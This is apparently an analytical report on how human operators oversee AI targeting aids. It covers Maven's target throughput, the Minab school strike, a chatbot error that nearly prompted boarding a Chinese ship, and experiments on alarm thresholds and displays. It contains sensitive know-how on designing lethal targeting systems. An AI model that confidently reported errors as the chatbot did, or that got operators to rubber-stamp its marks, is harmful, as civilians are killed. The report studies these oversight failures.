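The reports suggest that the military has mostly chosen more targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. More than 179 data feeds now flow into the system. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. (CSIS dates the figure of 179 to 2024 and reports that the number has grown since.)

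These figures are capacities, not counts of targets that people reviewed. The table shows the calculated time per target at full capacity, for assumed numbers of reviewers who each work 12 hours a day and do nothing else.

| Assumed reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |

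Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* refers to 1,000 targets an hour, which would give each member of a 20-person team 72 seconds per target. That is plenty of time to look at a box on a clear image, but probably not enough to compare new satellite pictures with old ones and look the site up in other databases. The time would halve if two people had to look at every target, and it would also shrink when work arrived in bursts.

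Handling more targets can use up all the time that automation saves. An anonymous official in Manson's book, cited by CSIS, credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. If the same staff handle 50 times as many targets, each target gets 2% of the time it got before. By Cukor's estimate, analysis used to take 3% of the original time. Even if the software did all the gathering, analysts would have a third less time to analyze each target. These are round numbers from interviews, so the result is only a rough illustration.

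Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to accept it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them. He seems to have complied without cross-checking. But this is one person's experience, reported second-hand, and GZERO Media does not report how many of the suggestions were correct. If nearly all were, accepting them quickly may have been sensible.

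### How accurate the detections are

Published accuracy figures for Maven are few and old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and buildings one week into the first combat trials in December 2017. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports roughly 60% accuracy. That figure was already public in early 2024, along with 84% for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. The software was trained mainly on images of deserts and was less accurate elsewhere.

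The objects and images probably differed between the 80% and 60% results, so the drop does not mean that Maven got worse. Neither figure describes the 2026 software or separates misses from false alarms. The comparison with analysts, who did better than Maven, is more useful. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that when people are better than the AI, the two together tend to do better than either alone. A test of analysts working with Maven's boxes would show whether that holds for Maven.

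Few public statements mention what the software misses, but a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of camouflaged targets. An operator who searched only where such software had put a mark would miss most of the camouflaged ones.

Civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US began trying early versions of AI there, according to *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026). The analysis found no evidence from Somalia for supporters' argument that AI protects civilians by making strikes more precise. The software may not have caused the rise, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

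### Planners against software in Nevada

In a two-week US Air Force test near Las Vegas in July 2025, teams with and without AI matched aircraft and weapons to already identified targets. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes.

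Some of the ten plans were unworkable. Claude gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. A bad plan loads the operator much as a false alarm does. If checking a plan takes more than about 95 seconds, checking all ten takes longer than the 16 minutes that people needed to write three of their own. An experienced planner might reject the infrared weapon in a few seconds, but only if they think to check the weather. Claude did not say how many plans failed, and he blamed some of the problems on the short preparation time.

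Operators are not always inclined to accept automated advice. The War Zone also mentions earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him. He no longer had to check its advice, but he also lost any help it might have given.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still listed it as a military site.

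Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that sources, including former military officials, blamed the strike on human analysts who had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Critics had blamed AI soon after the strike, but the sources said that the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They said this site had probably been on a list that the US had compiled over decades.

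Later reporting supports the explanation about old data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an investigation which found that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times and nobody corrected the entry, so human review had missed the error for years before there was any time pressure.

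However, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said the software played a larger role. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work on such lists from hours to several minutes. The officials said some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

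Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. If staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was current, they were relying on a check that Maven apparently did not make.

Several people reviewed the target after Maven recommended it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout. Reviewers who all depend on the same wrong record are likely to make the same mistake, so each additional reviewer adds little protection. By contrast, if five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, only about 3% of errors would get past them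 all.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have looked at other evidence. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of such specialists from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the team wasn't involved partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave it out of planning. More than 1,000 potential targets needed approval within days. Over three 12-hour days, the one remaining specialist would have had about two minutes for each target, and a team of ten would have had about 22.

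Both accounts trace the error to a database that people maintained, but they differ on whether Maven made the error harder to catch. The officials spoke anonymously and with hindsight, and they gave no measure of how busy the reviewers were. Their account fits the experiments in which busy people checked less, but nobody knows whether the reviewers would have found the school given another week.

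### A Chinese ship and a list of names in Gaza

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN first reported this in September, citing four anonymous sources, and Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* retells its account in detail. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

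Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the chatbot's error. The military then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN did not report how officials discovered the error. They may have found it through a routine check of the original intelligence or by luck.

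The chatbot's answer had the effect of an unusually hard-to-check false alarm, although a chatbot is not a target aid in the usual sense. When software draws a box on a video, the operator can still see the object inside it, but someone who received the finished report would have had to go back to the intelligence on the manifest. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

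Reports from Gaza describe much faster approval. Keating cites the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes that operators in Gaza spent only seconds on each target, and argues that AI systems give people more data than they can process. Hehir is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Israeli military disputed the reporting and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

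If 10% of the names were wrong, PPV was 0.90, a level at which people in experiments usually accept alarms unchecked. But in those experiments, mistakes lost people only a few points. Under Schuler's rule, checking a mark with a PPV of 0.90 is better than following it unchecked whenever the loss from checking is less than a tenth of the harm from acting on a false mark. When that harm is the death of an uninvolved person, even a long check easily meets this condition, as long as it has a good chance of revealing the error.

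### Whether approval shows control

Members of the US Congress took up this problem at a hearing on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told them human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing record, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, none of whom represented the armed forces. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two other policy organisations and a university ethics centre.

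A careful operator with an accurate aid has nearly the same approval rate as one who never looks at the targets, which supports the witnesses' main point. Investigators would learn more from how long the operator spent on each target, which images and records the operator opened, and how the operator responded to false targets inserted as a test.

### What the Army and the Navy did differently

Two older air defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, show how much an organisation can affect how operators use similar software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify threats automatically, and can either fire on their own or leave the decision to a person.

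The Army trained its Patriot crews largely through rote drills and taught them to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the units misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved engaging a wrongly identified track. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later faulted the displays, software, operating philosophy and procedures.

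Cross-checking a track takes a Patriot crew time as well as effort, and if the track is a missile, it gets closer during the check. Crews therefore have a strong reason to act quickly on missiles, but a much weaker one for aircraft, which usually leave more time. Crews who had practised one fast response may have used it for both missiles and aircraft.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors work to identify each radar track, even when the Aegis system could do it alone, and a training manual warned them that the equipment might fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned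 of an attack that weekend.

The Patriot crews accepted false alarms from their system, while the *Vincennes* crew raised a false alarm without one from theirs. More people can share the work of identification, but someone then has to combine their reports, which may be hardest when everyone is busy. Kahn and colleagues do not study workload, so they attribute the *Vincennes* error to extreme stress without separating the effects of fear from those of the number of tasks.

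A few accidents cannot show which service had the safer approach. The Navy manual that warns about faulty equipment is dated 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it is not evidence of how the ship's crew had trained.

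## Tests of changes to the aid and its display

An organisation can change the software as well as train its operators. The threshold is usually the easiest part to change, because this requires no new sensor or algorithm.

### Where to put the threshold

Signal detection theory has a rule for the best threshold. It uses the same kind of likelihood ratio, β, as Meyer and Kuchar's formulas for the operator, but applies it to the aid's score. The aid should mark every object whose ratio is above

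β = (non-targets ÷ targets) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, explain that the threshold should be higher when targets are rarer or when false alarms are more harmful relative to misses.

With 10 trucks among 1,000 objects, there are 99 non-targets for each target. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best β is 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99. Suppose the designer counted only the harm of acting on a false alarm, and including the operator's checking time would triple that harm. The best β is then 2.97, which is a large difference for the aid with a d' of 1.09.

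| | Operator's time left out (β = 0.99) | Operator's time counted (β = 2.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks marked, out of 10 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Other objects marked, out of 990 | 292 | 61 |
| PPV | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total cost, at 3 per false alarm and 100 per miss | about 1,170 | about 860 |

A designer who leaves out the operator's time therefore sets the threshold too low, and the operator gets about 300 marks instead of 64. The higher threshold makes the aid miss nearly four more trucks, so it is better only if the errors and the operator's time are weighted correctly. If a miss were 300 times as bad as the direct harm of a false alarm, the best β would be 0.99 again, even with the operator's time included.

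The rule simplifies a few things. It leaves out the time the operator spends checking correct marks, but including that time only raises β from 2.97 to about 3.03. It treats every unmarked truck as lost, although an operator with time to spare may find some of them. It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although the three-hundredth in an hour probably does more harm than the third. False alarms take time and may also make the operator less accurate, as they seem to have done when Monfort and colleagues put tank icons on houses.

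A low threshold can still be right when targets are common, as they were for the pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on cyber-security alerts, states the same rule as a probability. The software should raise an alert when the probability of a real threat is at least the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed threat. In the truck example, this cut-off rises from about 1% to about 3%. This version leaves out prevalence because the aid's probabilities should already include it. If engineers trained the aid on images in which half the objects were trucks and did not correct for that, its probabilities would be far too high for a search where trucks are rare.

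It is hard to put a value on a few seconds of attention. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) avoids the need to do so by starting from the number of cases people can review and finding the thresholds that perform best within that limit. However, it lets the software decide the clearest cases alone, while the operator of a target aid makes every final decision.

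### Whether operators should set it themselves

The best threshold varies during a mission. Trucks may be common near a road and rare in a forest, and a check is more of a burden when the radio is busy. Operators often learn of these changes first, which is the main argument for letting them adjust the threshold.

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, tested how well people set a cue's threshold. In two experiments, 72 and 57 engineering students set the threshold for a light that classed products as faulty or intact. The light was their only information about each product. They knew how common faults were and how many points each error cost, and they could reset the threshold after every ten products. For any setting they considered, some students also saw the PPV and NPV, some saw the hit rate and correct rejection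 rate, and some saw neither pair.

On average, the students moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. When false alarms replaced misses as the more heavily penalized error, the best β became nearly six times as high, but the students raised theirs only about 1.6-fold. Those who saw PPV and NPV adjusted almost correctly when faults became more or less common. They also lost the fewest points in the first experiment, 8.7 per product compared with 11.8 for students who saw no extra figures.

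Many students said they looked for a setting with about 95% on one of the two figures and about 85% on the other. This strategy could fail badly when targets are rare. For the truck aid at 1% prevalence, even a PPV of 80% would require a threshold so high that the aid marked about one truck in a million. Botzer and colleagues also expect the strategy to produce very few detections when faults are very rare.

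Setting the threshold also takes time. Students spent about 17 seconds on it at first and about 10 seconds later, and a drone operator would have to take that time from watching the video feed. The students had no other task, so the experiments cannot show whether busy operators would raise the threshold as they should. The experimenters also did not measure trust.

In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) write that users often choose thresholds badly because they react strongly to false alarms and have trouble collecting the information they need. An operator who raises the threshold notices the drop in false alarms at once, but may never learn about the extra trucks the aid misses.

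Imperfect threshold settings do not always reduce performance much. Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen in which people who adjusted the threshold themselves moved it the wrong way about 30% of the time, but still did nearly as well as people whose threshold the computer optimised.

Botzer and colleagues recommend that software set the threshold by formula wherever possible. But the formula requires knowing how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is, and both may be hard to know in a military search. Designers could work out two or three settings in advance, such as one for quiet watches and one for busy ones, and let the operator choose among them. These experiments did not test that option.

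### Telling operators how often the aid is wrong

If the threshold has to stay low, designers can tell operators how often to expect false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 university students who looked for mines in sonar images. Half of the images contained a mine. The aid drew a rectangle around each suspected mine and was right about 83% of the time at both settings. At one setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, and at the other, the rates were 24% and 10%. Every student used both settings, but the researchers told only half of them the false alarm rate beforehand.

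**Trust.** Informed students trusted the aid more. Neither group trusted it less at the setting with more false alarms.

**Accuracy.** Uninformed students became readier to report a mine when the aid reported one, while informed students' readiness hardly changed. Knocton and colleagues consider the steadier response better, because mines were equally common throughout. But it did not help the students tell mines from other objects. With the aid, students were right on 81% to 82% of images, about as often as the aid alone. In a later block without it, they were right on 84%. Practice may explain part of the higher figure, but the aid gave them little help.

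The experimenters did not measure workload. Students' response times were similar whether or not they knew the false alarm rate, so there is no sign that the information saved them effort.

The information in the printed instructions was inaccurate. They gave the false alarm rate as a share of all images, but the rate was a share of the images without a mine. They also linked the higher false alarm rate to fewer detected mines, although the aid detected more mines at that setting. If the students heard these instructions as printed, they may have trusted the aid more just because someone had explained it to them.

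A correct false alarm rate can also mislead. An operator told that the rate is 24% may expect about three in four marks to be right. That was roughly true in the experiment, where PPV, the share of marks that are right, was 0.79. But if only 1% of images contained a mine, PPV at the same setting would be below 0.04. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future experiments tell people the PPV instead.

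Schuler reanalysed data from an experiment by Du and colleagues to compare different kinds of information about an aid's accuracy. Sixty students did the same tracking and threat-detection tasks as in Schuler's drone experiment. Before they started, one group learned how often the aid was right overall, another its PPV and NPV, and another its hit rate and correct rejection rate. The table shows results from the second half of the session with the less reliable of two aids, which had a PPV of 0.54 and an NPV of 0.92.

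| | Told overall reliability | Told PPV and NPV | Told hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms checked | 68% | 74% | 65% |
| Silences checked | 49% | 14% | 64% |
| Right after an alarm | 77% | 85% | 77% |
| Right after silence | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Tracking score | 164 | 175 | 154 |

Students who knew the PPV and NPV rarely checked when the aid was silent, and were still right about as often as the other students. They used the time they saved to improve their tracking. Hit and correct rejection rates seem to have been the least useful information, perhaps because students had to combine them with a guess about how common threats were. Every group received some information, so the comparison cannot show how much telling people the PPV and NPV helps compared with telling them nothing.

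A second experiment by Schuler included such a group. It had 78 students and an aid with a PPV of 0.67 and an NPV of 0.75. Some students saw no figures, some saw the predictive values as percentages, and some saw them as frequencies. The informed students adapted slightly faster. By the third quarter of the session, they had settled on how often to accept alarms without checking them, while the uninformed students were still adjusting. But all three groups ended with similar total scores (276, 280 and 284), and accuracy did not differ reliably.

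The benefit was probably small because every student received feedback after each trial, so the uninformed group could learn the same facts from experience. Operators in the field may get no such feedback, so the information might help them more. These predictive values were also close to the point where either checking or accepting the aid's answer is reasonable, which left little to gain from knowing them. Schuler's two analyses do not cover trust or workload ratings.

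### Showing how likely each mark is to be right

A PPV is an average across all marks, but some marks rest on much stronger evidence than others. A likelihood alarm, also called a graded alarm, uses two thresholds to show how strong the evidence is. For example, objects above the higher threshold get a red alarm, and objects between the two get an amber warning. Operators could then accept most red alarms and mainly check the amber ones.

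People did roughly this in an experiment with 60 participants, which used a simulated chemical plant like the one in the cry wolf experiments. Both an ordinary alarm and a graded one raised 68 alerts for every 100 containers. The graded system showed 16 of these as alarms, of which 14 were correct, and the other 52 as warnings. Participants who could check the containers did so for 92% of the ordinary alarms. With the graded system, they checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms.

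People with the graded system completed more orders in the concurrent task than people with the ordinary alarm, whether or not they could check. The graded system improved decisions about the containers only when people could not check, since those who could check made few mistakes with either system. Trust was higher with the graded system, but it fell during the session among people who could check. This may be because they mostly checked warnings, which were wrong more often.

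Colours separate true marks from false ones less well when targets are rare. Suppose the truck aid uses both thresholds from the earlier table, with amber starting at a β of 0.99 and red at 2.97. It would produce about 64 red marks, three of them on trucks, and 235 amber marks, four of them on trucks. About 5% of the red marks and 1.6% of the amber ones would be correct. The operator would know to check the red marks first but could not accept any of them unchecked. Extra grades can also confuse people, and may have confused Zhou's students, who did worse than their 90% reliable aid.

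### Softer marks

A bright box can capture attention, so some designers have tried marks that stand out less. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) cites experiments by Kneusel and Mozer in which a soft blur over likely areas helped visual search more than hard-edged highlighting did. It then tests a soft mark with 40 male US soldiers in a moving virtual reality scene.

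Each soldier guarded a checkpoint as a figure in camouflage walked towards it. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, and also report a civilian who appeared at one of four windows. The aid marked the approaching figure with a yellow box in one block of trials and a soft yellow glow in another. A third block had no aid. The aid also had a one-in-three chance of wrongly marking each of the other civilians, so three or four wrongly marked civilians were usually in view.

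| | No aid | Box | Soft glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the figure at the decision | 27.7 m | 25.0 m | 27.3 m |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 36 | 38 | 45 |

Neither mark changed the number of errors in telling friend from enemy or the time it took the soldiers to notice the figure. With the box, they decided slightly later, when the figure was closer. Overall, they reported 87.5% of the civilians at the windows. With the soft glow, they reported 81% of the civilians who appeared while the soldier was looking at the figure and 90% of those whose timing did not depend on his gaze. This is tentative evidence that the glow may have narrowed attention, which it was supposed to prevent.

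The conditions differed on only one of the six workload scales, frustration, and the soft glow was significantly more frustrating than no aid. Several soldiers said the glow hurt their eyes, probably because the simulated glow flickered. A steadier glow might do better. The experimenters did not measure trust.

An aid could hardly have helped in this test, because the figure was easy to find in one of four fixed places and the marks did not show whether it was a friend. The soldiers also knew that only the figure in camouflage mattered, so they could dismiss a marked civilian at a glance, which they could not do with a shed that looks like a truck.

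### Displays of uncertain threats

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) had the aid estimate how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The aid showed this estimate above the box, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots, with more dots filled for a more likely enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the analysis covers 29 of them.

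The displays did not clearly reduce errors, but they changed which errors the soldiers made when the figure wore an unmixed camouflage pattern and started far away. With the box alone, an estimated 18% of "enemy" answers and 38% of "friend" answers were wrong, so the soldiers were more careful about calling someone an enemy. With the dots, 33% of "enemy" answers and 37% of "friend" answers were wrong. The bar had a similar effect.

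Gardony and colleagues conclude that the soldiers trusted the displays more when the figure was hard to see. But they did not ask about trust, and the soldiers may have had weaker evidence of their own, as in the poor-light experiment by Baker and colleagues. The result is also worrying, because a wrong "enemy" answer means treating a friendly soldier as a target. The aid's estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away, which is also when the soldiers seem to have followed it most. The estimates of 18% and 33% are imprecise, though, and their ranges overlap.

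Gardony and colleagues report no workload results, and a programming error made the response times unusable. The experiment also cannot show whether displaying uncertainty helps people reject civilians whom the aid marked by mistake. Those civilians had a box but no bar or dots, so in the bar and dots conditions the missing display showed that the mark was wrong.

### Putting the evidence one action away

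Designers can also make each check quicker. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, propose a way to do this for operators who must tell hostile drones from birds and harmless aircraft. When the operator selects a radar track, the system should point a camera at the object and open the relevant sensor panel. Next to each high-priority alert, it should show the latest camera image, a short history of the track and any radio identification. The operator would then not have to search several windows for the evidence.

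They also recommend that alerts show how serious and how certain a threat is. The system should group alerts that arrive close together and limit repeated alerts about the same track, and the map should show when a track's data are out of date.

The proposals draw on trials of counter-drone systems from several manufacturers. Doroftei and colleagues write that one-action access had a clear and measurable effect, but they publish no measurements and no controlled comparison with an ordinary display. The effects of one-action access on accuracy, workload and trust are therefore unknown.

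In theory, a better display should help. In Schuler's drone experiment, operators lost about four tracking points each time they made a check, so checking was not the best choice at any PPV. If a better display cut this loss to one point, checking would be the best choice at any PPV between 0.2 and 0.8.

Easier checks would also allow a lower threshold. In the truck example, a false alarm counted as one unit of direct harm plus two units of effort for the check. If the display reduced the effort of a check to half a unit, the best β would fall from 2.97 to about 1.49. The aid would then mark nearly six of the ten trucks instead of three. The operator would check about 186 marks instead of 64, but the total effort of checking would fall by about a quarter.

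These gains depend on the quick check being as good as the slow one. A camera image gives the operator evidence that is partly independent of the radar, but a summary drawn from the same faulty record as the alert would repeat the mistake. A camera that turns to each selected track also no longer covers whatever it was pointed at before. Doroftei and colleagues suggest measuring the time from an alert to a verified decision. A fair test would also have to count the wrong decisions and the other threats the operator missed in the meantime.
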